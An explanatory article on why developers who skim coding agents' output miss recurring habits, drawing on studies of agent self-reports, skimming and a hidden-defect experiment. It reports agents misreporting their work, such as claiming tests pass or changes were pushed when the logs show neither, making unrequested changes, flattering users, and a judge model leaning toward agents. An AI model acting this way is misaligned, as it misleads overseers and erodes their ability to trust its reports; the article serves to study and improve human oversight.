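# Why people who skim AI agent output miss recurring patterns in its behaviour

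## What skimming is and what counts as a behavioural pattern

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor, a command line or a browser. Much of the research on how people supervise agents concerns software developers, who give agents programming tasks and then decide whether to accept the results. An agent writes a lot of text as it works, and its user typically reads part of it and judges each result on its own. This works fairly well for finding errors but badly for finding patterns of behaviour that recur across dozens of responses.

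In an invented but ordinary example, a developer who maintains a small company's billing software has nine jobs to do in a day and gives each one to a coding agent. At nine o'clock she types that invoices in Swiss francs come out a centime wrong and asks for a fix. The agent searches the code, opens a file, changes four lines and runs a command. Each of these actions is a tool call, and the software around the agent automatically records it in a log. If she stayed to watch, she would see the trace, the interface's view of the same steps, with or without summaries. Before she leaves for a meeting, the agent stops at a permission prompt, a request that she approve one action before the agent takes it. The action here is a shell command, and she approves it. When she returns, she finds the agent's self-report, a closing message in which it says the rounding is fixed and the tests pass. She reads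 it, glances at the diff, the display of changed lines, and accepts the work. Her instruction and everything the agent did and wrote before she typed again make up one turn.

By six o'clock she has read nine self-reports, opened four diffs and answered about twenty permission prompts. Everything she accepted works. She has not noticed that in seven of the nine turns the agent changed a file without opening any others, or that six of the nine messages began by praising her description of the problem.

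Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) begin *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* with a very similar scene and call it an ordinary working pattern. Some people take this further. The developer Simon Willison (2026) counted 11 open sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, of the kind he leaves for an hour or even a day before returning.

### Skimming

Skimming means reading selected parts of a text to get its gist, while missing some of the detail. *Text Skimming* (Duggan and Payne, 2009) describes readers who skip words, paragraphs or whole pages. In one experiment, these readers remembered more of a text's important ideas than people who read only half of it, but no more of its details. *So Much to Read, So Little Time*, a review of reading research, reports that skimming can be two to four times as fast as ordinary silent reading but reduces comprehension.

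One reason to skim agent output is its volume. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that a typical session had about four turns, with an average of around ten tool calls and 2,400 words of output per turn. Good adult readers manage 200 to 400 words a minute, so a turn of that length takes six to twelve minutes if it reads as easily as prose, which code seldom does. Reading nine such turns in a day would take a developer between 54 minutes and an hour and 48 minutes, when she had delegated the work to save time.

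Most of the work is also good enough. Anthropic found at least partial success in 91 to 92% of sessions in which the user showed intermediate or greater expertise in the task. That figure should be discounted somewhat, because a Claude model judged the sessions from transcripts and partial success is a loose standard. Under the strictest definition, which also requires hard evidence such as passing tests or committed code, the share was 28 to 33%, though a session can succeed without leaving such evidence. Amplifying's *Claude Code*, a private tracker that covers public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, also reports that maintainers merged 91.4% of the proposed changes attributed to Claude between 31 August and 25 October 2026. But only 3.7% of the merged changes had a GitHub review record, so a merge is weak evidence that anyone looked closely.

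People often make this trade knowingly. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available and the system's past success. One let low-stakes output through but would not use AI output directly in high-value work. Another checked the system's work at first and stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. A third admitted that on a busy day they might not notice that their checking had lapsed. Careful reviewers also skim. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review.

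Oversight means checking an agent's work closely enough to find and correct what is wrong. A person can skim a good deal of that work and still oversee it if they slow down in the right places. A sensible reader chooses those places by asking whether a result is likely enough to be wrong, and the error serious enough, to justify ten minutes of reading. For the invoice fix, the answer may well be no. But the question covers one result at a time, so it leaves out what a close reading would have taught the developer about the next fifty.

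### Mistakes and patterns

A mistake is something wrong in one response, such as an invoice total that is off by a centime. To find it, the developer needs that response and a clear idea of what she asked for. A silent defect is a mistake that no failed test or error message reveals, such as a function that passes the project's checks but breaks on a rare input. The evidence is still in a single response, and someone who reads the code closely or writes the right test can find it.

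A behavioural pattern is a tendency that recurs across an agent's responses more often than the tasks call for. Even a careful reader can't identify one without seeing several responses and having some idea of what the tasks required. For example, opening only one file before a one-line correction is often right. Doing so in seven turns out of nine looks like a pattern if several of those changes affected code that other files depend on. If all nine changes were isolated corrections, there is no pattern.

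A pattern need not contain any mistakes. A quirk, often one of wording, is a pattern that looks harmless in any single response. When an agent keeps making the same mistake, the pattern is its tendency to repeat it. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful evidence on repetition. The study searched 20,574 recorded sessions for points where a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. After a session with at least one such episode, the next session in the same project had a 0.519 probability of containing one, compared with 0.336 after a session without any. Each of the study's seven forms of trouble was also more likely than chance to recur from one troubled session to the next. This does not prove that the agents had habits, because a difficult codebase and an exacting developer also carry over between sessions.

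### Four kinds of pattern

Patterns of wording are the easiest to picture, such as a stock opening, an overused adjective or a favourite metaphor. The standard example is the way OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) recounts that these could be charming in one answer but became hard to miss across model generations.

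A pattern can also lie in which steps the agent takes, in what order and how thoroughly. One such pattern is reading too little before an edit. Tang and colleagues attributed 11% of their 16,118 episodes to the agent acting before it had gathered enough information about the project, and the share rose to 41% among episodes in which the agent misdiagnosed a technical problem. In one type of case, the agent treated a build failure specific to one file as a problem with the cache. Another pattern is doing unrequested work. *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) reports that the agent it studied made changes after 38% of the prompts that had not asked for any change to the code. A reader who sees only finished results is unlikely to spot such habits, because they consist of tool calls, which are recorded most fully in the log.

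Slant in judgement is a consistent lean in one direction when the system evaluates something. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found a clear case in a language model they used to judge whether session logs supported the claims in agents' self-reports. They coded 99 of the claims by hand without seeing the model's verdicts. The model judged 67% of the claims supported, compared with 36% in the hand coding. Where the two disagreed, the model's verdict favoured the agent 37 times and went against it 7 times. Any one of those 37 verdicts might pass for a close call, and the lean appears only in the count. The model was a measuring instrument here, but an agent that reviews code or compares two designs could lean the same way. An older case is sycophancy, or excessive agreement and flattery, which led OpenAI to roll back a ChatGPT update in 2025 and which Willison (2025) called "an AI personality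 bug".

The remaining kind of pattern concerns how the agent reports its own work. In one of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined, the agent reported "All tests pass", but the log contained searches through test files and no test run. In another, the agent reported pushing changes to the remote copy of the project, but the log contained no push. A single report like this is a mistake, and it becomes part of a pattern when the agent tends to present unverified work as finished. This pattern is a problem for people who skim, because the self-report is the part they are most likely to read. A flattering report also gives them less reason to open the diff or the log, where they could see the agent's working habits.

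Tang and colleagues found inaccurate self-reporting in 22.58% of their episodes. Like all their figures, this one covers only problems that a developer objected to in the conversation, so a habit that no developer noticed is missing from the data.

### Six conditions for noticing a pattern

For the developer to recognise that her agent edits files after too little reading, six things have to happen.

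1. The interface shows the behaviour. This fails when the trace folds away or leaves out the steps in which the habit occurs.
2. The user reads what the interface shows. This fails when she goes straight to the closing message and passes over the rest.
3. The user registers the behaviour as odd. This fails when the response looks normal by itself, as a one-file edit usually does.
4. The user remembers it. This fails when the detail has faded before the next case turns up.
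5. The user compares it with other cases. This fails when she measures each result against its own task and never against earlier results.
6. The user attributes it to the agent and not to the task. This fails when she puts the recurrence down to a messy codebase, a vague instruction of her own or chance.

What the interface shows is partly a matter of taste. On Hacker News, bcherny, from the Claude Code team, described adjusting the default view to avoid overwhelming people, and conceded that the result had not worked well for some users. Showing more is not enough, because people leave much of what is on the screen unread. Participants in *Why AI Agents Still Need You* reviewed the diff after 67% of the responses that changed code, and the agent's explanation after only 31%.

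Memory is the condition with the least evidence. In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, titled after a participant's remark during the task, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four professional engineers produce a small script with an agent, then immediately questioned them without access to the code. None could correctly state how many functions the script contained. The sample is tiny, and few programmers would try to remember that number, but an agent's procedural habits consist of details that are about as easy to forget. Someone who remembers the details may still not compare them. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues described not caring which commands the AI issued as long as it reached the end goal. A person who checks only whether the goal was reached has no reason to compare one day's commands with another's.

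The cause of a behaviour is hard to identify even with the full conversation. The record did not show the cause in 26.85% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues collected, or in 48% of those involving inaccurate self-reports. Users can also notice a real recurrence and blame the wrong part of the system. Willison quotes Anthropic's account of a bug in Claude Code that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. A user who noticed the repetition could easily have blamed the model or their own prompts instead of the surrounding software.

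A reader can catch a mistake the first time she sees it and registers that it is wrong, but to recognise a pattern she has to register and remember several cases, and the losses compound. Suppose, for illustration, that the developer sees, reads, registers and remembers one case in ten, and that the habit occurs in ten responses. On average she remembers one case and has nothing to compare it with. Her chance of remembering two or more is $1 - 0.9^{10} - 10 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^{9}$, or about 26%, and she still has to compare them and rule out the tasks as the explanation. This calculation treats the cases as independent, which is probably wrong in practice, because once she has registered the oddity she may start watching for it, or get used to it and stop seeing it.

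## How much agents write and how much their summaries leave out

An agent's habits show up in the work it does between the user's instruction and its closing message. The user can look for them by reading everything the agent writes, but that takes more time than most people will spend. If she relies on the closing message instead, she learns about only a small part of the work.

### The time it takes to read everything

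Anthropic found that an average Claude Code turn contains 2,400 words of output, which takes about ten minutes to read at 238 words a minute. A typical session of four turns takes about forty minutes. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that 238 words a minute was the average for silent reading of English non-fiction. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, so a range of 200 to 400, which gives six to twelve minutes per turn, is probably too fast.

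The ten-minute estimate assumes ordinary non-fiction, and harder text takes longer. One of the tests behind the popular figure of 300 words a minute used primary-school texts, and a similar test with college-level paragraphs gave 212. Reading speed may also depend on purpose. Brysbaert cites older estimates by the reading researcher Carver of 450 words a minute for skimming, 200 for learning a text well enough to answer questions on it, and 138 for memorising it. At those speeds the same turn takes about 5, 12 or 17 minutes. These figures are rough, because Brysbaert found no evidence that readers have such separate speeds, apart from a difference between reading and scanning. But they suggest that someone who wants to remember what the agent did, to compare it with next week's work, needs more than ten minutes.

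It's also unclear what the 2,400 words consist of. Anthropic writes that Claude reads files, edits code, runs commands and writes that much "output" in each turn, and a chart in the same study calls it text output per prompt. The main text doesn't define the term further. If the count includes code, the user would see part of it in the diff. If it includes reasoning that the interface hides, she couldn't read all of it.

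The average ranges from about 600 words per prompt in sessions with novices (two and a half minutes of reading) to 3,200 in sessions with experts (more than thirteen minutes). There also tends to be more to read when people delegate more. Claude took about eight actions per turn when the user made over 80% of the decisions about how to carry out the work, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the decisions about what to do.

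### Three records of the same work

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed 5,851 sessions, with 355,942 tool calls, to find out how much of the work the closing message covers. The data came from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers recorded while working on their own projects. Claude Code accounted for 82.9% of the sessions analysed, so the results mostly describe one product.

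The study compares the log and the self-report with the plan, which is what the agent said it would do, in prose or in a task list. Only the last message of a session counts as the self-report. To make the three records comparable, the study converts each into a sequence of actions, sorted into six types: reading, writing, executing commands, fetching things from the network, organising the work, and everything else.

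They then used a language model to split each self-report into separate claims, and matched each claim to at most one action in the log. Simple rules handled claims that named a file or a command, and a language model handled most of the rest. Omission is the share of logged actions that no claim matches. If the log has $n$ actions and the claims match $k$ of them, then

$$\text{omission} = 1 - \frac{k}{n}$$

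An omission of 0 means that the report refers to every action, and an omission of 1 means that it refers to none.

### A ten-action example

Suppose the developer who maintains the billing software asks her agent to add a due date to the reminder email. The agent says it will open the email template, open the file that calculates due dates, edit the template and run the tests. It then does this:

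| | Action in the log | Type | Sentence that refers to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches the project for "reminder" | read | |
| 2 | Opens the email template | read | |
| 3 | Edits the template | write | first |
| 4 | Runs the tests, which fail | execute | |
| 5 | Edits the template again | write | |
| 6 | Runs the tests, which fail again | execute | |
| 7 | Opens the file that calculates due dates | read | |
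| 8 | Edits the template to use the function in that file | write | second |
| 9 | Runs the tests, which pass | execute | third |
| 10 | Opens the template to check it | read | |

The self-report has three sentences: "I added the due date to the reminder email. I connected it to the shared due-date function. All tests pass."

Every sentence in the report is true, but the report covers only three of the ten actions, so omission is $1 - 3/10 = 0.7$. The seven missing actions include both failed test runs and the late opening of the file the agent most needed, which it had planned to read before editing anything.

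If the agent had followed its plan and got the edit right the first time, it could have sent the same message, so the developer can't tell from the self-report which way the agent worked, however carefully she reads it. Reading fifty such reports wouldn't reveal the habit either, because the agent could edit first and read later in most of its turns without mentioning it in any closing message. The diff wouldn't help much, because it shows which lines changed but not which files the agent read or when.

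### One action in eleven

Mean omission was 0.906 across the 5,115 sessions for which the researchers could calculate it, so the average self-report mentioned about one action in eleven.

Their second measure, recoverability, estimates how much of the log someone could reconstruct from the report alone. They gave a language model only the self-report, asked it to list the types of action the report implied, and compared that list with the log. If the list has $g$ entries, the log has $n$ entries, and $m$ entries match by type, the score is $F_1 = 2m/(g+n)$. For the reminder email, the list would be write, write, execute, and the score would be $6/13$, or 0.46. The mean in real sessions was 0.202, which the researchers describe as recovering about a fifth of the log. No human readers took part. Even a perfect score would mean recovering only how often each type of action occurred, not which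 files the agent opened or in what order.

Length explains most of these results. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Since a claim can match only one action, such a report has an omission of at least $1 - 4/59$, or 0.93. A list of four correct action types scores $8/63$ for recoverability, or about 0.13. The study's medians were close to these values, at 0.949 for omission and 0.143 for recoverability.

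The study also compares the last message of a session with the log of the whole session. In a session with several turns, someone who reads the closing message of each turn will learn about more than one action in eleven, but will still miss most of them if each message is as brief as the one about the reminder email.

### Drift towards the plan

A report can also make the work look more orderly than it was. The researchers tested for this by asking whether a self-report resembled the agent's plan more than it resembled the log. They called the result the repair index:

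$$C(R,X) = \frac{\text{LCS}(R,X)}{|R|}, \qquad \text{Rep} = C(R,P) - C(R,L)$$

$R$ is the report, $P$ is the plan, $L$ is the log, and $X$ is either the plan or the log. LCS is the length of the longest sequence of action types that appears in both records in the same order, with gaps allowed. The index runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when the report is closer to the plan. In the example, the report's sequence is write, write, execute. The log contains all of it, but the plan contains only write, execute, so the index is $2/3 - 1 = -1/3$ and the report is closer to the log.

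The 2,327 sessions with all three records had a median index of exactly zero, and 38.7% had a positive one, so reports showed no general tendency to resemble the plan. But the index rose with divergence, $1 - \text{LCS}(P,L)/|P|$, the share of the plan that the log does not contain in the planned order. An increase in divergence from 0 to 1 was associated with a 0.77 increase in the index. When agents had departed furthest from their plans, their reports tended to resemble the abandoned plan more than the actual work.

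This would be a worse problem for the reader than omission, because the report would point her towards steps that the agent never took. But some of the relationship comes from the formula. If the log contains the entire plan in order, any sequence that the report shares with the plan is also in the log, so the index can't rise above zero. This maximum rises as divergence grows. Controlling for the lengths of the three records barely changed the relationship, but it doesn't remove the limit on the index.

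The six action types are also too coarse to show some departures from a plan. The log for the reminder email begins with read, read, write, execute, which is the planned sequence of types. Its divergence is therefore zero, even though the agent skipped the file it had said it would read before editing. A tendency to read the wrong files would be just as hard to see in these numbers.

### The check that failed

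Language models did much of the reading in this study, so the researchers checked two stages by hand. In the first check, they compared 50 passages with the planned steps the model had extracted from them. Of the 171 extracted steps, 33 were not in the text, and the model missed at least one clearly stated intention in 9 of the 50 passages. The combined score was 0.81, above the threshold of 0.75 set in advance.

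The model failed the other check, which compared its verdicts with a hand coder's on whether the log supported each of the 99 claims. The two agreed on only 56% of the claims, and the model tended to favour the agent. Cohen's kappa was 0.185, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An earlier attempt that allowed a verdict of "partial" did no better, with a kappa of 0.106.

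The researchers therefore drew no conclusions from the measure that depended on these verdicts, the share of claims with no supporting action in the log. They still report the figure, 35.3%, and regard it as a lower bound because the model was lenient. The hand-coded sample can't give a better estimate for all sessions because the researchers drew it from each of the model's verdict categories, not simply at random.

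The measure of omission relies partly on the same model, which matched many of the claims to actions. The researchers argue that a lenient model could only credit a report with too many actions, so true omission would be higher than measured. That seems right about leniency, but they report no hand check of the step that split the self-reports into claims. Any claim the model missed in that step would make omission look higher than it was.

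### Why leaving things out isn't deception

A summary has to omit most of what happened, because a message describing all 59 actions would be another log for the developer to skim. The researchers say their results don't establish intent or show that the reports were wrong about outcomes.

The formula counts every action equally, so it can't detect when a report misleads the user by leaving out the one thing they needed to know. Suppose an agent makes nine searches and deletes a folder. A report that mentions only the deletion gets the same score as a report that mentions only one of the searches. About 0.3% of the tool calls in the study matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents, and leaving one of those out of a report matters far more than leaving out a search.

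Thin reports also seem to be normal rather than a sign that a session went badly. Omission was about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. (The abstract reports no such difference, but the results section gives this small one.) Recoverability was almost uncorrelated with divergence from the plan. A user therefore can't treat an uninformative report as a warning to open the log.

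Some patterns do appear in the closing message, such as praise for every request. If the agent tends to say that tests pass when it hasn't run them, the reader will see the claim but has to check the log to find out that the tests weren't run. The summary is most likely to leave out habits in how the agent searches, reads and edits.

### Claude Code hides the model's reasoning

The reasoning a model writes before it acts could supply some of what its summary leaves out, such as a guess about the cause of a bug or a reason for not opening a file. In early 2026, Claude Code stopped showing summaries of this reasoning by default.

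In April, during a dispute over whether Claude Code had got worse, bcherny wrote that the interface now hid the reasoning "since most people don't look at it". He is Boris Cherny, who leads the product, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*. Cherny added that doing without the summaries reduced delay, that the model still reasoned as before, and that users could switch the summaries back on. Unless they do, they see a collapsed stub in place of the reasoning, according to *UI & Display*, an unofficial copy of the settings documentation. The transcripts stored on the user's computer also omit the raw reasoning while it is hidden, so anyone who goes back to them later won't find it there.

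Cherny gave no figures, but it's plausible that most people ignored the reasoning. Some of the people who replied to him did pay attention to it. One stopped Claude when the reasoning went in the wrong direction, and another often realised while reading it that they had left something out of the prompt. A third had set up a program that interrupted the agent whenever its reasoning contained certain expressions. These included "pragmatic", which in this user's experience introduced the wrong fix, and "pre-existing issue", which the user said the agent applied to faults that were never pre-existing.

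This user noticed a recurring pattern in text that most people apparently never read. The diagnosis may not hold for everyone, since another user replied that Claude had correctly identified pre-existing faults in his projects. Even so, a default based on what most people look at can remove the evidence relied on by the few attentive users who are most likely to notice a pattern and tell others about it.

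The loss may matter less than it seems, because a model's written reasoning is not a reliable account of how it reached an answer. One commenter quoted Anthropic's own research, which found that an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mentioned the hints it had used only 25% of the time. Another had often seen Claude write confused reasoning and then take the correct action. The log is more reliable than the reasoning for showing which files the agent opened before an edit.

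According to Anthropic's settings documentation, Claude Code also shows a one-line recap, shorter than the closing message, to users who return to the terminal after a few minutes away. For the reminder email, one line could fit the due date and perhaps the passing tests, but hardly the two failed attempts or the file that the agent opened too late.

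## How people check an agent's finished work

The developer with the billing software has only a few minutes to decide whether to accept the agent's finished work. Research on reading gives a fair idea of which parts she'll look at and what she'll miss in them. An experiment from October 2026 shows what else programmers do, such as running the code or questioning the agent, and how often that uncovers a defect.

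### How skimmers choose what to read

Duggan and Payne studied skimming by giving students too little time to read a whole article. In their first experiment, 32 students had just over five minutes for an article of about 3,000 words, spread over 11 pages with headings. To finish, they would have had to read 600 words a minute, about two and a half times the average speed. They then judged whether 54 statements agreed with the article. Each student also had about five minutes with a second article, but could open only half of it and had to read that half straight through.

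The skimmers remembered more of the important ideas. Duggan and Payne's explanation is that a reader keeps a rough sense of how much she is learning from a paragraph and jumps to the next one when the rate drops below some threshold. If she has less time, she sets the threshold higher. Psychologists call this satisficing, or settling for what is good enough. Eye-tracking in the second experiment fitted this explanation, since skimmers spent longer on the first half of a paragraph than on the second. They also favoured the top of each page and the earlier pages of the article.

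The rule works only if the beginning of a passage is a good guide to the rest. Magazine articles usually meet that condition, because their writers put the main points first. Duggan and Payne point out that skimming will fail if the important facts are scattered evenly or at random. A diff is probably closer to this second case, because the line that breaks credit notes can be near the bottom of the third file, below forty harmless ones. The agent's closing message tends to start with its main point, usually that the job is finished. A reader who stops after two sentences has learned what she most wanted to know, but may miss a caveat at the end.

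It's less clear how well skimmers pick out what matters. In four experiments with short texts, published in 1982, the psychologist Michael Masson found that faster reading harmed memory for important and unimportant statements about equally. In Duggan and Payne's second experiment, skimmers also did not reliably do better than people who saw only half of every paragraph, whichever half they saw. Much of the benefit of skimming may therefore come from sampling the whole text instead of stopping halfway. However, in *Skim reading by satisficing*, Duggan and Payne reanalysed the eye movements and concluded that readers did focus on the most important information, and that this improved their scores.

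The advantage also depended on how easily readers could move between topics. It disappeared when they had to go up and down a hierarchy of pages, and returned when the researchers added direct links. An agent's work is often spread over a message, a diff and a collapsed trace, so people checking it may have similar difficulty.

In two of the four experiments, skimmers were also more inclined than other readers to accept a statement as consistent with the text, whether or not it was. Someone who has skimmed a diff may be similarly inclined to accept the agent's description of it.

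Readers also choose between texts. In *Adaptive browsing*, Wilkinson, Reader and Payne (2012) found that learners who had less time spent a larger share of it on the easier texts, and that more demanding goals shifted them towards the harder ones. The closing message is usually the easiest part of a turn to read, which would explain why a hurried developer starts and finishes there. But participants in *Why AI Agents Still Need You* looked at the diff about twice as often as the agent's explanation, so developers don't always choose the easier text.

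Reading slowly doesn't guarantee understanding either. Strukelj and Niehorster (2018), in *One page of text*, compared several ways of reading similar texts. People who checked the spelling read slowly and evenly across the whole page and skipped fewer words than ordinary readers, but they understood less. A developer who checks a diff line by line for untidy names could likewise understand less of what the code does.

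### False details that fit the context

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people say two, although the biblical story is about Noah. *Memory and the Moses illusion* (Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh, 2010) describes how people miss the error but later show that they knew the right name. *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions* adds a question about the line Louis Armstrong spoke when he first set foot on the moon. People usually accept that question too, although they know he was a jazz musician. Offering people money for correct answers weakens the illusion only slightly, so carelessness isn't the whole explanation.

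People miss a false detail more easily when it is close in meaning to the true one. *Moses Illusions, Fast and Slow* (2025) found that this closeness tended to drive both how often people missed the false detail and how strongly they sensed that something was wrong. People who gave the wrong answer showed some sensitivity to the error by being less confident, even when they had little chance to think. So a reader may faintly doubt a detail and still read on.

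Suppose the agent reports in its closing message that it applied the new rounding to invoices and credit notes, when it had changed invoices and payment reminders. The developer knows which files hold the credit notes, and she may have seen the names of the changed files a minute earlier. But the claim still sounds plausible, because credit notes belong with invoices. If the agent had mentioned the login page, she would probably have questioned it at once.

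People can catch more errors when text is harder to read. *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* describes two experiments that presented questions containing a false name in either a clear or a difficult font. People noticed the false name more often in the difficult font, apparently because they relied less on the first answer that came to mind. But the difficult font also led them to give fewer correct answers to questions that contained no error, so a hard-to-read display would lead to more mistakes in the many cases where the agent's message is accurate.

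Agent text is fluent throughout, and an agent can describe a step it verified and a step it assumed in equally smooth sentences with the same formatting. A colleague's hurried note might at least become vague where he was unsure. Headings and bold type help readers find topics, according to *How task instructions and topic signaling affect text processing*, but they don't mark which statements are doubtful. The same paper cites a study in which only about 20% of adult readers made extensive use of a text's topic structure. None of these reading experiments used agents' reports, so applying them here is an inference, but they suggest that a reader who slows down only when the text looks wrong will often see no reason to slow down.

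### What users remember about their own checking

Dissanayake and colleagues began by interviewing 12 people for about half an hour each: four undergraduates, four graduate students and four working professionals. The interviewer described the experience of carrying on with AI output after checking it only a little, then asked for examples.

Several people judged the work by whether it visibly ran. One asked an agent to build something, checked a few functions and moved on without reading the code. Another looked into what the agent was doing only when the result didn't work. People who stayed active in the conversation weren't necessarily thinking about it either. One person described long exchanges in which they wrote only "yes", "no" and requests to fix whatever had just failed.

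The interviewees differed in whether they noticed such lapses at the time. One knew when they were not checking and called it a problem of discipline. Another realised only after the AI had cited an article that did not exist, which "snapped me out of it". People could report only the lapses they had eventually noticed, so the interviews give little evidence of how often lapses pass unnoticed. The researchers needed tasks with known defects to measure that.

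### An experiment with hidden defects

The experiment's analysis included 36 people aged 19 to 35 with at least basic knowledge of Python. Each worked through six short tasks, in two rounds of three. In every task, the participant asked a coding agent to write a single function, and the agent put its code straight into the file. In each round, the code was correct once, contained a silent defect once, and failed visibly once, with a comment that explained the problem. The researchers varied the order of these conditions between participants but kept it the same in both rounds for each person.

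Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and reopen the task description. The code had to pass a set of built-in checks before they could hand it in. They were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement. After the first round, they saw how their first three solutions had done.

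One task was to calculate what each member owed from a list of charges, refunds and cancellations. The defective version ignored refunds, so for a member with a charge of 40 and a refund of 40, it returned a balance of 40 instead of zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily expose the error. The participant had to test a refund or read the line that handled refunds.

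Participants resolved the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. (One of the 72 planned tasks had no usable result.) Resolving it meant noticing the problem and also correcting it. The rate varied a great deal from task to task:

| Task | What the defective code did | Resolved | Mean confidence, out of 5 | Mean time, in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts | Merged back-to-back classes as if they overlapped | 1 of 12 | 4.08 | 8.7 |
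| Attendance | Dropped members from the lists of further classes they attended | 3 of 12 | 4.08 | 7.3 |
| Equipment | Kept the first status listed for a machine instead of the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 | 7.9 |
| Waitlist | Kept the first request listed for a member instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 | 6.4 |
| Tags | Separated "HIIT" and "hiit" again after merging them | 6 of 12 | 3.83 | 10.1 |
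| Billing | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 | 6.1 |

The 39% average therefore reflects these six defects as much as the people. With six defects like the one in Conflicts, it might have been below 10%. The researchers had not expected this spread when they piloted the tasks.

### Where the checks went wrong

Most participants did more than the minimum. In 65 of the 71 tasks they took at least one step beyond the compulsory checks. The 43 failures divide as follows:

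- In 6, the participant relied on the compulsory checks alone.
- In 23, the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code without saying what to look for.
- In 5, the participant tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect.
- In 5, the participant produced output that exposed the defect but did not recognise what it meant.
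- In 4, the participant recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it.

The first two groups, in which people never tested a particular requirement, make up two thirds of the failures. The exact numbers depend on the researchers' hand coding of participants' messages and test code. A second coder agreed with the first on 75% of a sample, so a few cases might belong in a different group.

Some participants handed the checking to the agent as well. One asked it to write tests, then ran them. Another pasted in the instructions and told it to handle the edge cases. This can work, but if the agent has misunderstood how refunds behave, its tests may repeat the mistake and pass anyway. Another participant noticed that the requirements mentioned mixed upper and lower case, but the supplied example didn't include it. The participant wrote a test for this, and it failed.

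More information may not solve the problem. Some people saw the wrong output from a test they had chosen themselves and still thought it was correct.

Participants dealt successfully with 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. They made extra checks in about 91% of tasks in both rounds, but the share of tasks in which they recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%. More of their checks also addressed a specific requirement, although that increase could easily be due to chance. One participant had been sure of all three early solutions, but began to suspect traps after learning that one had failed. Practice probably helped too, and the design can't separate its effect from that of the feedback. Developers seldom get such prompt feedback at work about the defects they have accepted.

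### Feeling thorough and being thorough

After each task, participants rated how confident they were that the code met all the requirements. They gave a 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they had left a silent defect in place. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had resolved the defect, at 4.30 against 4.12 in the first round and 4.22 against 3.94 in the second. Seeing their first results did not reliably make their later confidence more accurate.

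A second rating, of how thoroughly participants had checked the agent's suggestions, was more useful. It averaged 4.14 for resolved defects and 3.49 for missed ones. The rating worked for comparing tasks done by the same person. Sixteen participants resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task they got right. It didn't work for comparing different people, since those who generally rated themselves highly had not spent noticeably longer or run more tests than those who gave low ratings. A developer will learn very little from asking herself whether she is confident, but she may learn something from asking whether she checked this result less than usual.

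Even that rating has a weakness as a warning sign, because people gave it after finishing. Someone who has just found and fixed a bug has reason to feel thorough, so the rating may partly result from finding the bug rather than predict it.

The same problem affects the time measurements. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they resolved the defect and 5.8 on those in which they missed it. Some of the extra five minutes must have gone into the repair, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes of checking would have resolved the other defects. The comparison between tasks also suggests that more time isn't enough unless people use it to ask the right question about the code. People spent an average of 8.7 minutes on Conflicts and nearly all failed, while they spent 6.1 on Billing and most succeeded.

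### Eye movements, heart rate and pauses

The researchers hoped to find a signal during the work that would show whether someone was really evaluating it. Participants wore smart glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that measured their heart and breathing.

The gaze data did not consistently distinguish successes from failures on the silent-defect tasks. Across all of these tasks, people who resolved the defect had fewer fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) per minute, 147 against 167, and made fewer and shorter jumps between spots. But some people's eyes move more than others', and this comparison mixes such differences between people with differences between their tasks. Among the 16 participants with one success and one failure, the difference in jumps was no longer reliable, and there were about seven more fixations per minute during the success. Gaze data also shows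 where people look but not what they expect to find there, so a participant could look directly at the line about refunds without asking whether it should subtract them.

Bodily signals did worse. The pulse data from the glasses were too noisy to use. None of the watch's measures reliably differed between correct and defective code, or between resolved and missed defects. Physical arousal fell gradually during the session, probably because people were getting used to the laboratory. The researchers averaged these measures over whole tasks, which could have hidden a brief reaction to a suspicious line.

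The best automatic signal of whether participants resolved the defect was the share of time they spent not typing. This was 62% in tasks where they resolved it, compared with 43% where they missed it. They may have been reading or going back over the requirements. Because this was one of 21 keyboard and mouse measures, the result needs confirmation in another sample. It suggests that software which treats activity as a sign of attention could mistake less attentive users for more attentive ones. But people may also stop typing to look at their phones, and one interviewee admitted to scrolling through YouTube while the agent worked.

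### After a visible failure

The person whose AI had invented an article said the experience had reminded them to verify things. The experiment made it possible to test how long such a reminder lasts. When a silent defect came directly after a visible failure, participants resolved 12 of 24 defects (50%). When one correct task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11 (9.1%).

If this result holds, one good answer undoes most of the caution that a bad one produces. That would make an agent's habits much harder for people to notice, because most of its results are good and the next odd one would usually arrive after most of their caution had faded.

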